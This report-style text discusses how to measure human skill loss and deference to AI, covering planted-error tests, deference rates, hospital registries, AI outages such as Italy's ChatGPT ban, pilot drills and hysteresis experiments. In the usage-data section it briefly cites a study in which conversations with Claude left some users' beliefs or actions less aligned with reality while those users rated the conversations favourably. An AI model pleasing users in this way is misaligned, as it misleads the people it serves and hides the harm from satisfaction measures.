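A planted-error test directly measures how well people catch an AI's mistakes. Someone inserts known errors into the AI's output and records how many the checker finds. For example, a radiology department could alter 20 of its 500 AI drafts each month and have a second person intercept any altered draft that the reader missed. This would produce a monthly series of detection rates, and the number of planted errors would not depend on the software's quality.

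The share of errors caught is not enough by itself, because a reader can raise it by objecting to everything. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good drafts from bad ones from the willingness to object. Let H be the share of planted errors that the reader flags and F the share of sound drafts that the reader flags by mistake. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 16 percent becomes −1. Then

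ability = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance to object = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

The table shows an invented department in one year and two versions of the next.

| | Errors flagged | Sound drafts flagged | Ability | Reluctance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Second year, less willing to object | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Second year, less able | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

In both versions of the second year, the readers fail to correct almost twice as many errors as before. More training would help readers who have lost the ability to spot errors. It would do little for those who see the errors but have too little time to dispute the software's output, or who expect to be blamed for delays.

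The largest recent results come from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, in which people could consult a chatbot that sometimes gave faulty answers. Participants were 71 percent accurate when the chatbot was right, 46 percent without it and 31 percent when it was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The 1,372 participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it 19.7 percent of the time, according to the report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Time pressure and rewards changed how well people did overall, but faulty advice lowered accuracy in every condition.

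These figures do not show whether people who accepted a wrong answer missed the mistake or had doubts and went along anyway. Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence even when the chatbot was wrong, which suggests that many did not notice the mistakes.

Two other papers from 2026 look more closely at willingness. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and when participants are paid for accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants separately rate how often an adviser was wrong and how likely they would be to follow it in a real situation. A person who gives high ratings on both has noticed the errors and would defer anyway.

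Habits of checking also affect whether people catch errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve an AI agent's every step stop paying close attention. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its automatic tests. A planted error would expose this shortcut only if it were subtle enough to pass those tests. Planting errors can also change behaviour, because readers who know that 4 percent of drafts contain a planted mistake will probably check more carefully.

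### Deference

Measuring deference requires both the share of right advice that a person accepts, r, and the share of wrong advice they accept, w. Someone who uses AI well has a high r and a low w. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who opened the chat followed right advice more than 90 percent of the time and wrong advice about 80 percent of the time, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

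A simple log of how often people accept the AI's output combines these rates. If q is the share of advice that is right,

overall acceptance = qr + (1 − q)w.

Suppose a careful reader accepts 95 percent of correct advice and 30 percent of wrong advice. If the software is right 60 percent of the time, the reader accepts 69 percent of its advice. If the software improves until it is right 98 percent of the time, the reader accepts 94 percent. In the log, this would look like a large increase in deference, but the reader is as careful as before.

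Better software also makes w harder to measure. At 98 percent accuracy, 100 drafts contain about two errors, too few to estimate how often the reader accepts wrong advice. The remaining errors are probably subtle, so w could rise even if the reader stayed just as vigilant. Planting errors of a fixed difficulty avoids both problems.

Measured deference can also depend heavily on whether people form their own answer before seeing the AI's. In Shaw and Nave's figures, the drop from 46 to 31 percent implies that faulty advice misled roughly a third of those who would have been right alone, compared with 1.7 percent in *AI, Take the Wheel*. The questions and the people differed, but the lower figure also comes from people who had formed an answer before they saw the AI's. If a hospital began hiding AI drafts until readers had recorded their own opinion, measured deference might fall sharply within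 a week.

#### Usage data

AI companies have far more frequent records than any hospital, but most of what they publish concerns delegation. For example, Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads does not measure how often its staff accept bad work. Sharma and colleagues' study of real conversations with Claude comes closer to measuring this. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it found that some users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality, and that those users rated the conversations favourably. Satisfaction scores would therefore be a poor indicator of this kind of harm.

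Usage logs could still suit the models in which delegation is the variable that slows down, but changes to the product also affect use. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites Wang and Lee's analysis of 1.8 million prompts, in which people gave the model more detailed guidance once they could see what their use cost. A new price display could therefore change the logs without changing people's abilities.

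### Whether the records could carry an indicator

Most of these studies measured each person or group at only two or three points, too few to compute a useful autocorrelation. Hospital registries cover years, but the figures for a single doctor are very noisy. One experienced doctor's figure in Pedersen and colleagues' study rose from 14 percent in the first phase to 28 percent in the last, and even that could be chance with so few examinations.

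Suppose a doctor does 100 unaided examinations a quarter and finds an adenoma in about 25% of them. Chance alone then gives the quarterly rate a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. If the doctor's real performance varies by 2 percentage points, a true autocorrelation of 0.8 appears in the record as 0.14. If recovery then becomes half as fast, the recorded autocorrelation rises only to 0.27. Establishing that difference would take about 450 quarters of data before the slowdown and another 450 after it.

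Pooling the results of 20 doctors helps only if their performance rises and falls together, for instance because they share a rota or a supervisor. If their good and bad spells come at different times, the real fluctuations cancel out along with the chance variation.

Okumura and colleagues used a simpler tool, the cumulative sum, which detects a decline in a doctor's average detection rate. In its basic form, with a target rate of 25 percent, each examination that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to a running total, and each one that finds none subtracts 0.25. The total stays roughly level while the doctor meets the target. If the doctor's true rate drops to 20 percent, the total falls by about 5 points per 100 examinations.

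The longest series is for programmers. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and inferred AI use from indirect signs, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs of AI use gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6 percent of the average gain. Yao found no significant slowdown among those who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. His explanation is that the qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI to replace practice rather than support it.

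Codeforces contest ratings cover eight years, but they have two serious faults as data for an early warning indicator. A rating measures skill relative to other users, so it would not change if everybody got worse together. Codeforces also does not enforce any ban on AI, so a rating may partly reflect the AI's skill instead of the user's. The elite contests measure unaided performance, but they provide only occasional team scores, so their record is short.

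The conditions under which every series is measured also keep changing. In Pedersen and colleagues' study, the less experienced doctors had on average 17 months more experience in the last phase than in the first. The share of their patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom they found fewer polyps, had dropped from 26 to 15 percent. Either change could hide a loss of skill. Each new software version adds another break in the series.

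People's output while they use AI is the easiest measure to record and the least informative. In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) points out that a school that judged the tools in the Bastani experiment only by practice work might have declared them a great success. Asking the students would not have corrected the mistake, because those who used the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as their classmates. Tsipursky also describes customer support agents who kept some of their gains when their AI assistant was unavailable, so good output does not always hide a loss of skill.

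### Many departments measured alike

The case for monitoring is strongest where many hospitals, firms or schools measure the same thing in the same way. Norway's national endoscopy registry, which Pedersen and colleagues used, already records polyp detection by a common definition. If hospitals adopt AI at different times, those that haven't yet done so form a comparison group. Such a group in Poland could have shown whether detection fell everywhere when the screening programme stopped.

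The hospitals would have to keep doing some work without AI. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 12,214 examinations with AI and 5,390 without, so this is feasible on a large scale. In the Polish trial, the software was on or off according to the date, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators and schedule regular practice with the AI off.

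Examinations without AI may miss more adenomas. In the study of 17,604 examinations, doctors using AI found adenomas in 29.5 percent of patients, compared with 27.3 percent without it. In the trials that Zhou cites, the rates were 44.7 and 36.7 percent. Every 100 examinations without AI might therefore leave two to eight patients with an adenoma that AI would have helped the doctor find. Practice without AI may also preserve doctors' skill, so the monitored hospitals could become less dependent on AI than the rest.

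With enough hospitals, researchers could compute variance across them at one moment instead of waiting decades for one hospital's record. Suppose 100 hospitals each perform 500 unaided examinations a quarter. Their usual detection rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and each hospital's rate fluctuates around its usual level with a standard deviation of 2 points. If recovery from these fluctuations becomes half as fast, their variance doubles, but the variance across hospitals rises by only 9 percent because most of it comes from lasting differences between hospitals. If researchers first subtract each hospital's own baseline, as Masuda recommends, the variance rises by 52 percent. Chance would typically move the comparison by about 20 percent, so only the larger rise would be detectable.

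Even so, the warning would come fairly late in the approach to a fold. The same 50,000 examinations a quarter would be enough to detect a fall of about one percentage point in the average. A change that moves all hospitals together would also show up in the average but not in the variance across hospitals.

A wider spread can have other causes. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers worked with AI and then did a task without it. Junior lawyers did no better on average than the control group, but more of them did badly and more did well. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. A hospital group with the same pattern would see variance rise with no tipping point nearby. The group could distinguish the two explanations by following its departments for longer. Departments recovering slowly from chance setbacks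 would eventually change places, but if they had settled into different ways of using AI, the same ones would stay at the bottom.

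## Testing recovery directly through outages and withdrawal

Variance and autocorrelation are indirect evidence of how fast a system recovers. A more direct test is to disturb the system and time its recovery, as researchers did with cyanobacteria in the laboratory. For reliance on AI, the obvious disturbance is to take the AI away for a while, as unplanned outages sometimes do.

A single large disturbance can replace years of passive observation. Suppose that a department's skill has a return rate of λ and that its ordinary fluctuations have a standard deviation of s. An event then pushes skill a distance of k × s from its usual level. If researchers follow the recovery with accurate tests, they learn about as much about λ as they would by watching ordinary fluctuations for a time of

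k² / (2λ).

If λ is 1 per year, a disturbance of eight standard deviations gives as much information as 32 years of watching, and most of it arrives in the first year. A disturbance of one standard deviation gives only as much as six months of watching. The method therefore works best when ordinary fluctuations are small. Eight standard deviations is a drop of 8 points on a test if the standard deviation is about 1 point, but 40 points if it is 5. No hospital would allow a 40-point drop, which might itself push the department past the tipping point.

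Recovery time also doesn't show how far away the threshold is. Recovery from a small push depends on how steep the valley is near the bottom, while the distance to the threshold depends on how wide the valley is. In the model by Park and colleagues, two departments could recover equally fast even though one had a threshold half as high as the other's. A harder push would show more about the threshold but could also cross it.

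Output can also recover for different reasons during and after an AI outage. During the outage, it may recover as people find other ways to work. Once service resumes, it may return to normal because the AI is doing the work again, even if nobody's skill has changed. Even a department that depends completely on AI could therefore return to normal output within minutes of the software's return.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

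Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and Italians regained access four weeks later. Economists compared Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries, using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

In the first estimate, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output, measured by releases of finished software versions, fell by around 50 percent for two business days and then recovered. The fall occurred only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

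Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced this one. It compared Italy with Austria, France and Spain, using data on more than 36,000 users. Over four working days, the ban had no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced users became slightly more active, perhaps because they wasted less time on faulty code from the chatbot. But the chance that a user would close an issue, such as a bug report, on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.4 percent.

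A longer comparison, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and did find a fall. Italian output was 6.4 percent lower during the ban than it would otherwise have been. After access returned, it did not differ significantly from its level before the ban. The 6.4 percent is an average over four weeks, so it doesn't show whether programmers were already adapting before they got ChatGPT back.

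Measuring that recovery perfectly would still reveal little about lost skill. ChatGPT had been out for only four months when the ban began, so few programmers had gone long without practice. Many could also switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that stayed available, or get around the block. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italians took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages during the ban, which suggests that ChatGPT had been helping some of them learn.

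Investors reacted more strongly than programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the ban cost Italian firms with high exposure to the technology about 9 percent of their market value relative to firms with low exposure. This estimate reflects investors' expectations, which may differ from the firms' actual losses.

### Shorter outages

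*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines how ChatGPT outages affected American share trading. Eight major outages occurred during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) reports that trading volume during outages was roughly 10 percent below its average level. The drop appeared only about 30 minutes into an outage, presumably because investors could act for a while on what they had already learned. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) estimates a fall of 5.6 percent for small investors alone, after allowing for differences between companies and times of day.

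These figures show that people were using the tool, but the outages were too short to show how they would adapt. Some of the missing trades may have happened later.

Outages in a customer support centre provide better evidence about skill. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents whose software suggested replies to customers. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that when the software failed, agents who had been using it still outperformed those who never had. Agents who had used it for one month were hardly faster during an outage than before they got it, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this gain.

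This is evidence against the assumption that delegation always erodes skill, although the agents were learning replies they could reuse. The estimates are also noisy, because outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual conversations. Outages of general AI services may also coincide with unusual use. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes disruption to Claude as clustering around surges in demand and new model releases, when people may behave differently even if the service works.

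#### When people choose to go without

Planned withdrawals can last longer than outages. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work for four days without language models and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until they could use AI again, and one stopped trying to write perfect English to her professor. An employer who counted only finished work would miss the lower standards. Completing the postponed tasks would also raise output once the AI came back, making the recovery look stronger than it was.

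The study had ten participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how common these responses are. It also probably missed some of the most dependent users, since one participant said she would not have joined in a week when she had a coding assignment.

METR (2026) had the same problem on a larger scale. It offered developers $50 an hour to work on their own tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each one. More developers than in its earlier study declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, although the pay had also fallen from $150 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks from the study, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A hospital that let its staff volunteer for such a test would probably underestimate its dependence on AI, because the people and cases most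 affected would be missing.

### How airlines keep pilots in practice

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. Airline pilots typically return to a simulator every six to twelve months, where examiners test how they handle failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration also recommends more manual flying when workload is low, as Park and colleagues note in *The enrichment paradox*. On a normal flight, a pilot may fly by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes.

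Skills fade at different speeds. Park and colleagues cite work by Casner and Schooler in which pilots kept their motor skills but lost some of the thinking skills that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of the aircraft's situation. But the evidence on motor skills is mixed. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded in 2016 that automation erodes fine control. A radiology department should therefore test whether its staff can find and interpret an abnormality, since a doctor could still dictate a fluent report after losing some of that ability.

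People also relearn lost skills faster than they first learned them. Margondai and colleagues accept this but argue that in aviation and medicine the delay is the failure, because the skill is missing when people need it. If a radiologist needs two weeks of unaided work to regain the skill, the department could cope with giving up the software permanently but would struggle during a three-day outage.

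In simulator checks, examiners compare each pilot with a fixed standard, and pilots who fall short retrain. The examiners don't need to estimate a return rate or know whether the loss of skill has a tipping point.

### Battu's path experiment

Battu's proposed test for hysteresis, described earlier, compares the unaided performance of teams that reached the same level of AI use by different routes. Researchers would also retrain a random half of the teams.

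Battu's illustrative model shows what the results might look like. The table assumes that a unit of time is a year and that every team starts with a capacity of 0.95 and ends up with an AI use of 0.40. At that level of AI use, the stable capacity is 0.80 and the threshold is 0.20. The figures are new calculations from the model's equation.

| History before settling at 0.40 | Capacity on arrival | Two years later | Eventually |
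|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Two years at full AI use | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Four years at full AI use | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0 |

Two years after the change, both groups of teams that had used AI fully are far behind the rest, but only the group that had used it for less time is recovering.

Retraining makes the experiment more decisive. If retraining raised the four-year teams from 0.07 to 0.25, they would be above the threshold and keep improving after the course ended. If it raised them only to 0.15, they would decline again. The strongest support for hysteresis would be a gap that persists without retraining but closes, and stays closed, after enough retraining.

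If the gap closed without retraining, that would be evidence against hysteresis for the length of exposure tested. There could still be a threshold at longer exposures, because the two-year teams in the table recover even though a threshold exists. Gaps that closed after every length of exposure, including several years of nearly total reliance, would be much stronger evidence that the loss is reversible. A lasting gap could also have a cause other than hysteresis, such as the best people leaving during the years of heavy AI use, so researchers would need to keep following those who left.

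The test without AI should be short because a long withdrawal is itself a treatment. In this model, it lowers the threshold to 0.05, so even the four-year teams would eventually recover.

### A schedule for one department

Timing the recovery of skill in a single department would be impractical. Suppose a department in Battu's example has reached an AI use of 0.50. Two weeks without AI would raise its capacity by only about 1.5 points out of 100. Three months would raise it by about 9 points, and researchers could then bring the AI back and time how quickly the gain faded. But the department's average capacity would have fallen from 95 points to 71 before the withdrawal began, and an ordinary test would have shown that decline.

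A department of 20 radiologists could instead track its average performance. Every quarter, each radiologist would read 60 archived scans without AI. The scans would come at random from a collection with known diagnoses and a fixed mix of difficulty. At 75 seconds per scan, this would take each person 75 minutes, though complicated scans would take longer.

The department would use its first two quarters as a baseline and raise an alarm if accuracy later fell at least 3 points below it. If true accuracy stayed at 90 percent, chance alone would cause an alarm in about 1 percent of years. If it fell to 85 percent, the next quarterly test would trigger the alarm about 95 percent of the time. Normal variation in the staff's performance would cause more false alarms, so the department should first respond to an alarm by repeating the test.

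This would not show whether the department could keep up with its work during an outage. To test that, it could hold an unannounced one-day drill twice a year and time how long it took to clear the backlog. Suppose each radiologist completes 80 reports an hour with AI and 48 without it, the speeds implied by Abboud's figures.

| Reports arriving per radiologist per hour | Spare capacity with AI | Backlog after eight hours | Time to clear it with AI |
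|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 10% | 192 | 3 working days |
| 76 | 5% | 224 | 7 working days |

Recovery becomes much slower as spare capacity shrinks, even though everyone is as skilled as before. It would be reasonable to raise an alarm if clearing the backlog took more than five working days. Hiring more staff would restore the old recovery time, so this kind of slowing doesn't imply hysteresis.

### The costs of drills

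Testing on archived scans takes staff time but puts no patients at risk. In a live drill, the hospital could keep the AI running but hide its draft from radiologists until they had signed their own reports. Patients would still benefit from the AI's check, though urgent findings might arrive a little later. Managers should agree beforehand when to end the drill, for instance if urgent scans wait longer than a set time.

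A delayed check is harder to arrange in colonoscopy, because the doctor has to find a growth while the instrument is still inside the patient. It's hard to justify missing more adenomas in order to measure the return rate more precisely. The case for unaided practice is stronger if it also protects later patients by preserving the doctors' skill.

In the model by Park and colleagues, practice without the AI preserves skill. With AI capability at 0.90, average skill settles at 0.127 if the AI never fails, 0.16 if it is unavailable 5 percent of the time, and 0.346 if it is unavailable 25 percent of the time. Park and colleagues compare such planned practice to fire drills.

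Frequent drills would change the skill they were meant to measure. Drills on two days a year, less than 1 percent of working days, would hardly affect skill in this model. Weekly drills would nearly double it, from 0.159 to 0.305 in a version where the AI also fails 5 percent of the time. A department that practised every week could stay competent while similar departments lost their skills, so its results would be a poor guide to how the others would perform. A hospital group could measure the effect of weekly practice by randomly assigning some departments to it and giving every department the same quarterly test.
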